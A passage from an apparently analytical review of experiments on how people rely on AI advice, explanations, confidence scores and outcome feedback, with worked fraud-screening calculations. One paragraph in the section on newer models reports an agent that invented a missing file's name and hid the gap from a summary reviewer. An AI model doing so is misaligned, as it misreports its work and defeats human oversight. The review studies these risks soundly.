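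Unfortunately, the groups did not receive the same advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, so it was right on 16 of the 20 cases in that condition and on 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. Because the published rates show how often each group followed right advice, it is possible to estimate how much this matters. They imply 88.9 percent with the bare diagnosis and 92.4 percent with the reasoning, so the share of all cases in which a radiologist followed a right diagnosis was

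bare diagnosis: 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 percent

step-by-step reasoning: 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 percent

The difference is 7.2 points, the whole reported gain. If the radiologists had followed correct advice 88.9 percent of the time in both groups, the extra correct diagnosis alone would have produced a difference of 4.4 points, leaving 2.8 points attributable to the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this problem in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage. They also repeated the comparison using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were uniformly right or uniformly wrong in all three conditions. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with the reasoning, 89.6 percent with the bare diagnosis and 95.8 percent with the list,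 and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This second analysis is fairer but weak, because the percentages imply that only eight cases remained, and radiologists without AI already got 78 percent of those right, which left little room for improvement.

Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4 percent of the time when they saw the model's reasoning and about 28 percent of the time when they saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63 percent of the time, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. The researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0 percent) as when it was sound (90.8 percent). If they had been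 checking the steps, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

The trial shows that step-by-step prompting was the best of these three ways to use GPT-4, but it doesn't show that reading the reasons was what helped. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups, so there was no complementarity.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations helped people little on one task and a great deal on another. The participants were Israeli university students in technical subjects, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer and so had a reason to pay attention.

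In the first experiment, 27 students did visual puzzles, working out the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer, then slipped to 48.8 percent with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanations did not help the students spot the AI's errors either. On puzzles the AI had got wrong, the students were right about a third of the time both before and after they read the explanation.

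The second experiment assigned 100 other students to five groups of 20. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI got six right. Students without AI got 24.6 percent right. Those who saw the AI's answer got 53.5 percent, and those who also saw a written explanation got 57.0 percent, still below the AI's 60 percent. Students with written explanations followed 84.2 percent of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones, or 13 out of 80. Students who instead saw the model's probability for each option corrected 30 out of 80.

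In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded from this that written explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors and that probabilities work significantly better. In the current version's discussion, they say that these differences were not significant. The displays also differed in source as well as form. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and text for the written explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, supplied the heatmaps and probabilities. Each group's puzzles were selected separately, so some groups may have had easier ones.

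In the third experiment, 80 students in four groups answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, but this time ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations.

| Display | Followed right answers (%) | Corrected wrong answers (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
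| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer wrong answers. Students with explanations also scored 12.5 points higher than the AI. No group answered these questions without AI, but students who saw only the AI's answer got fewer than half right. The result was therefore very probably complementarity, meaning that students and AI together did better than either would have alone.

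The contrast arises partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, since both are text. To check a sentence about rotating shapes, the reader must first picture what it describes, much as the people in the maze experiment had to trace a route that the AI gave in words. Cohen and colleagues favour a similar account but acknowledge that the tasks also differed in the model used and the quality of the text.

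It cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts' rationales were also written comments on a text, and students who saw them scored 17 points lower. Cohen and colleagues took those rationales from Bansal and colleagues, whose own participants had gained nothing measurable from explanations on such questions. A difference in the instructions to the models may matter more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about every option and how it related to the argument. Even when ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option, its text therefore discussed the right one too, so students could compare the two instead of reading a justification of only one. To test whether this matters, researchers could show one group a model's comments on every option and another group the same model's comments on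 only its chosen option.

The students' ratings matched their accuracy better than in many earlier experiments. On the puzzles, they rated the probabilities highest for clarity and trust, and on the logic questions they rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest. They also gave the most correct answers with those displays.

### Explanations beside the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants. Each participant saw eight claims, along with a verdict of true or false on each from a small language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and a figure for the model's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Participants could click to open two documents that the model had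 used, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Display | Used right verdicts (%) | Used wrong verdicts (%) | Opened all documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8 | 35.5 | 83 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 57 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 55 |

Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But far fewer people opened every document when they had explanations. This arguably saved effort, since they decided about equally well with less reading. However, the documents were the only independent check on the model, and someone who stops opening them depends on the explanation to summarise them accurately. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one wrote that the explanations made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

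Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the verdicts successfully. That is plausible, and participants said they had used the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them. The design also steered people towards the AI. In early trials, participants asked to decide whether the claim was true tended to read the documents and ignore the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

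The paper's results on trust need a correction. It reports the same positive correlation overall between trust and following the system as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which draws on the same experiment. But it also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, in each of the three groups. The groups hardly differed in trust or in how often they followed the system, so the two results can't both be right. The negative numbers may be correlations between trust and use of the documents, which had a correlation of −0.29 overall.

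### Conversational advice on lung disease

Doctors increasingly get AI advice in a chat window. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 patients each with a prototype modelled on Docus.ai, a commercial diagnostic assistant. The doctors studied the case notes for up to 90 seconds, read the AI's diagnosis and its explanation, and then chose among three diagnoses. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. In half of the sessions, the researchers made the AI wrong more often.

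The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which was between 95.5 and 97.3 percent for all four. Accuracy had almost no room to improve, and no group worked without an explanation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help. Format did affect speed and trust. Doctors took 88 seconds per case with tables and 106 seconds with flowcharts. Their trust was 4.17 out of 5 with highlighted text and 3.02 with tables, though they were equally accurate with both. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred highlighted text, several of them because it was familiar.

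The doctors' trust in the AI also fell from 4.66 to 2.72 when it was less reliable, while their accuracy fell by only two points. They had evidently noticed its mistakes, which would have been harder for doctors who needed its advice to make the diagnosis.

### Newer models and longer tasks

These experiments used models that are now old. The radiologists saw output from a version of GPT-4 dated February 2024, which was more than 20 months old when the trial began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted shapes so poorly that Cohen and colleagues had to supply the counts for some puzzles. The fact-checking researchers chose Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, partly because they could run it themselves. ChatGPT-5 is the most recent of the named models, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than all of them.

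As models become more accurate, people gain more from following them and less from catching their errors, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtler than a miscounted shape. Better models do not necessarily give more informative reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the smallest models but saw no clear trend among the commercial ones, and more reasoning effort helped only a little.

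Language models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, after which a person may review a summary instead of a single answer. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a model that needed a file for one step of a task invented a file name because its instructions told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A reviewer could have found the problem by opening the folder, but not by reading a summary of the task, which would have contained an ordinary file name. The fact-checking results suggest a risk that reviewers won't check, because people opened fewer documents when they had a good paragraph to read instead.

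## Other ways to help people judge a recommendation

Designers can show people some of the information that explanations leave out, such as how often the system is wrong. They can also change what a person has to do before accepting advice, or choose which cases a person sees.

### The record on similar cases

The simplest addition is a count of how often the system was right on cases like this one. Take the 400-dollar order with two failed payment attempts, from the new market where the model does badly. To find similar payments, the software needs a measure of distance. If 200 dollars counts for as much as one failed attempt, it could use

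distance = √[ (difference in value ÷ 200)² + (difference in attempts)² ]

Suppose these are the five nearest past payments from the same market, all of which the model recommended accepting.

| Order value (dollars) | Failed attempts | Distance | Outcome | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 2 | 0.10 | Genuine | Right |
| 340 | 2 | 0.30 | Genuine | Right |
| 320 | 2 | 0.40 | Fraud | Wrong |
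| 400 | 1 | 1.00 | Genuine | Right |
| 500 | 1 | 1.12 | Fraud | Wrong |

The screen would show "right on 60 percent of similar payments". With only five cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 95 percent, so the figure means almost nothing. For larger numbers of neighbours, the margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[ a × (1 − a) ÷ k ]

where *a* is the share of right recommendations and *k* is the number of neighbours. If *a* is 75 percent, the margin is 19 points with 20 neighbours and 6 points with 200. With the retailer's 21 percent cut-off, a recommendation to accept has to be right at least 79 percent of the time. Telling 75 percent from 79 takes about 450 neighbours, and the most distant of those may have little in common with the payment on the screen.

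The count can use facts that the model doesn't, such as the buyer's country, so it could reveal the problem in the new market. It also needs records of known outcomes. The retailer's records would mainly cover accepted payments, which may have looked safer in ways the distance formula doesn't measure.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people a model's accuracy on similar cases. The 272 online participants in the United States each judged whether 40 people earned more than 80,000 dollars a year, and learned after every decision whether they were right. They received advice from a random forest that was right about 32 of the 40 people. The researchers grouped similar cases with a decision tree trained to predict the forest's mistakes, rather than with nearest neighbours. The screen showed the forest's accuracy within the relevant group,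 for example 82.5 percent, beside its overall accuracy of 80 percent.

The researchers arranged for half of the forest's errors to come with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The table's last two columns give the odds of following the wrong advice in each case, relative to the odds for people who saw only the prediction.

| Display | Correct (%) | Odds when the figure was low | Odds when the figure was high |
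|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| With the model's confidence | 82.5 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| With accuracy on similar people | 81.5 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study for doctors, reporting that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while information about its performance on similar cases did. Both statements are true when each group is compared with people who had no AI, whom the researchers recruited separately. But the group given the similar-case figure scored only 1.9 points higher than the group given the overall figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

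The original results also point against the summary's claim that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. When the figure was misleadingly high, people were significantly more likely to follow wrong advice than if they had seen the prediction alone. The figure did somewhat less harm than a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. A similar-case record should help most when a confident prediction has a poor record behind it, but participants never saw this combination because the researchers chose only cases where the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both above 80 percent or both below it.

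More encouragingly, both figures about doubled the odds that people followed right advice, without raising the odds overall that they followed wrong advice. People who saw either figure became better at telling good advice from bad, which explanations seldom achieve. The similar-case figure had this effect even though the tree identified the forest's mistakes with only 66 percent accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

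A confidence score needs no store of similar cases. For a random forest, the software can average the probabilities that the individual trees give, and most neural networks produce a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. Whether that number deserves to be read as a probability depends on its *calibration*. A system is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

share of recommendations that are right, among those shown with confidence *c* = *c*

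Recommendations shown with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time. If they are not, the confidence score is badly calibrated, and developers can often correct it by comparing scores with known outcomes and fitting a curve that converts raw scores into more accurate probabilities.

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but wrong for a particular market. Suppose the fraud model shows 80 percent confidence on a large batch of payments that it recommends accepting. Two thirds come from the established market, where 90 percent of these recommendations are right, and one third from the new market, where 60 percent are. Overall, ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80 percent are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the batch. An analyst who reads it as a 20 percent chance of fraud will accept every payment, because the cut-off for rejection is 21 percent. But the chance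 of fraud in the new market is 40 percent, so accepting a 400-dollar payment there costs 3 × 0.4 × 400 = 480 dollars on average, while rejecting it costs 0.8 × 0.6 × 400 = 192 dollars.

People respond to the confidence an AI displays. In Cau and Spano's *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025), 288 online participants judged eight loan applications each. Those with AI support followed it significantly more often when it displayed high confidence, and found the decision less demanding. Yet participants ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as the least important information on the screen, below the applicant's details and the explanation. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed how often people agreed with the AI but did not measurably improve their accuracy.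 In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, students corrected more of the AI's errors with probabilities than with written explanations, but the difference was not significant.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to advice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its correctness. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a scripted AI that was right on ten of them. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the AI showed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the labels matched the AI's correctness, and by 2 points when they were reversed.

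The reversed labels led to worse decisions whether people started with a right or a wrong answer. When wrong advice came with high confidence, people abandoned a right answer about 46 times for every 100 times they kept it, compared with 14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence. People who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI offered the right one with low confidence.

These results exaggerate what a real confidence score could do. A label that is "high" only when the advice is right almost reveals whether the advice is right. Calibration describes many cases together, although Fregosi and colleagues call a single confident error miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the recommendations it displays with 90 percent confidence, and users can't tell from the score which ones are wrong. The experiment also had no condition without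 labels, so it cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out.

A display can also account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing security analysts a calibrated probability of an attack, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation that weighs the harm of missed attacks against that of false alarms. If a missed attack is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the recommendation is to investigate whenever the probability exceeds about 9 percent. With a random forest, this rule cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. Counting each missed attack as ten false alarms, the weighted total of errors fell by 93 percent.

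No analysts took part, however. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated them with fixed rules, and a study with 40 people is only planned. The simulated analyst at baseline investigates at 50 percent, and the one who sees raw confidence scores investigates only at 70 percent, so the claim that such scores cause missed attacks is largely an assumption of the simulation. The gain comes mostly from lowering the threshold, which a company could do without changing the screen. The safety rule for uncertain alerts adds nothing in this setting, because it covers probabilities between 45 and 55 percent, which are already far above the 9 percent threshold. It is not yet known whether tired analysts would follow a recommendation to investigate an alert that is probably harmless.

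### Warnings about known weaknesses

Developers can also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start. This takes a few minutes once and adds no reading to each case. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried it with 418 lay people in Britain, who each saw an AI system assess 15 skin lesions. The screen showed a melanoma score, a heatmap, and a reliability score based on whether the network processed the image the same way as similar training images.

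Before the task, the researchers gave five groups different introductions. One received minimal information, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The last saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the system's output.

That warning did not make people more wary. Average trust in the individual predictions was 73 out of 100 with the warning and 67 with minimal information. People may take openness about a weakness as a sign of competence, or they may trust a system more when they have been told more about it. The second explanation fits the finding that the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that saw both kinds of example without a warning.

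Ventura and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether trust matched the system's real performance. The introduction explained about 3 percent of the variation in that match, and the particular set of 15 cases explained about 31 percent. Participants did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. They only gave ratings and made no decisions about patients, so the experiment does not show whether a warning changes reliance.

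This warning was also hard to use, because someone looking at a photograph cannot tell whether rotating it would change the system's answer. The software could rotate the image itself and report whether the score changes. A warning that a system has never been tested on children is easier to apply, because the user knows when the patient is a child.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach changes the procedure rather than the information people see. *Cognitive forcing* is any step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use practices such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI advice, people usually record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This step needs no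 calculation and works with any model.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. People liked it less, and the designs that worked best tended to be the ones they found most annoying. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. A hospital that introduced such a step might therefore give the most help to staff who already check carefully.

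Later results are mixed. Deciding first seemed to help the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease trial when the AI was wrong. But Cau and Spano cite warnings from several studies that higher accuracy after a first answer may only mean that people agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong. The puzzle solvers who received correct but hesitant advice also tended to stick with their first answers.

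The retailer's analysts spent about 51 seconds on a payment when they had the score. If recording a first answer added ten seconds, each analyst would get through about 16 percent fewer payments. Some would probably learn to click any answer just to see the score. A company could limit the extra work by asking for a first answer only on some cases, such as the expensive ones.

### Evidence for and against each option

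Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support need not recommend anything. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which helps people rule out unlikely options and then gives evidence for and against whichever ones they want to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual practice of "recommend and defend". A skin clinic's system might list melanoma and two other plausible conditions, with the findings that support or contradict each, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

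One way to calculate the evidence is as a *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a finding is under two possibilities:

weight = log [ probability of the finding if fraudulent ÷ probability of the finding if genuine ]

Suppose the billing and shipping addresses differ in 40 percent of frauds and 10 percent of genuine payments. A mismatch then has a weight of log 4, or 1.39 in favour of fraud. If the account is more than five years old in 20 percent of frauds and 50 percent of genuine payments, an old account has a weight of log 0.4, or 0.92 against fraud. If 15 percent of payments are fraudulent, the odds of fraud start at 15 to 85. The two findings together change the odds to (15 ÷ 85) × 4 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is a probability of 22 percent, just above the retailer's cut-off. The multiplication is valid only if the two findings are independent both among frauds and among genuine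 payments. Weights calculated from past payments contain information about real outcomes that SHAP values lack, but weights calculated from the model's probabilities repeat the model's mistakes.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with giving a recommendation and an explanation, and with giving an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than those who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they also rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people who saw evidence for each option took no longer to decide. The good results that students got from ChatGPT-5's comments on every answer option also suggest that this approach helps.

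Participants in the 2024 experiments also paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own background knowledge. That may be sensible for lay people, but a call screener who knows that a father is in jail needs to use that fact even if it isn't on the list. The approach also gives up some of the benefit of an accurate system. The primary care physicians in the skin-disease trial already underused the AI's suggestions, and would probably have gained even less from a display without suggestions. The approach seems better suited to decisions where the person is at least as good as the model.

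### Handing over only some cases

Where the retailer's software should draw the lines between automatic decisions and human review depends on how well the analysts do, as well as on the model. With only the score on the screen, they caught 49.3 percent of the frauds and blocked 12 percent of the genuine payments. Let *p* be the probability of fraud and *r* the cost of a review as a share of the payment's value. The expected costs, also as shares of its value, are

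accept automatically: 3*p*

reject automatically: 0.8 × (1 − *p*)

send to an analyst: 3*p* × 0.507 + 0.8 × (1 − *p*) × 0.12 + *r*

If reviews were free, an analyst would be the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 6 and 32 percent. If a review costs 50 cents and the order is worth ten dollars, *r* is 0.05 and the range narrows to between 9 and 29 percent. These ranges assume that analysts do equally well at every level of risk, which is doubtful, and they are based on the error rates of three people. But the calculation shows why the best range for review is not simply the one where the model's prediction is least certain. A 50 percent chance of fraud is the most uncertain prediction possible, yet these analysts would miss so many frauds at that level that automatic rejection costs less.

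Selective hand-over, in which the model passes only its low-confidence cases to a person, saves more labour than any display. But it depends heavily on calibration, because no person sees the cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

A random sample would help with both the hidden errors and the gaps in the record. If the retailer sent one in every thousand automatically approved payments to an analyst, it could look for kinds of fraud that the model misses. If it also let through a small random share of the payments it would normally decline, it would find out how many were genuine. Some of those payments would be fraudulent, and the retailer would lose money on them. A hospital could not withhold treatment at random without a proper trial.

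### Learning from outcomes

People might also learn when to trust a system by using it and seeing the results. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gave some support to this idea, but two experiments from 2026 show that whether people learn this depends on the kind of feedback they get.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited 105 physicians for one experiment and 118 for another through an online platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

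In the first experiment, the drug raised the recovery rate from 20 percent to 70 percent. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients with the "high" label but only 56 percent of those with the "low" label. At these rates, each physician left about 13 patients with the "low" label untreated, and treating them would have led to about seven more recoveries. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for patients with the "high" label and 51 for those with the "low" label. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

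In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the right answer was zero. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug contributed. That would explain why the ratings were high, but not why they differed between the labels.

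The physicians' treatment choices were part of the problem, because they determined what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three patients with the "high" label untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. They also saw about 19 treated patients recover in that group and 12 in the other, simply because they had treated more patients with the "high" label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could be reasonable when doctors know nothing about a disease and have no reason to think the system is faulty. Real patients also have histories and symptoms that might reveal a bad label.

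Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave much clearer feedback. American psychology students discussed five two-option questions about science, logic or probability with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The assistant was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

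Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, 21 percent gave in to the assistant that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 48 percent gave in to that assistant and 38 percent gave in to the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Four conversations without feedback had not taught the students which assistant to trust. In the first experiment, where the last question was one the student was unsure about, the assistant persuaded 61 percent even after the students had been told that it was wrong four times.

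Feedback also made students more likely to be persuaded by the reliable assistant when it was finally wrong. It persuaded 67 percent of those who had seen its perfect record confirmed, nearly 30 points more than without feedback. Students had learned how often the assistant was right, which is useful, but not how to recognise when it was wrong.

Feedback at work usually resembles what the physicians got. Outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck and on what the person did, so nobody can mark the advice right or wrong after each case, as the researchers did for the students. To learn from such feedback, people have to keep several running totals in their heads, but software could keep the totals for them. After the first drug experiment, a typical tally would have shown that 19 of 27 treated patients with the "high" label recovered, as did 12 of 17 with the "low" label, about 70 percent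 in each group. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether physicians who saw such a tally would stop believing the labels.
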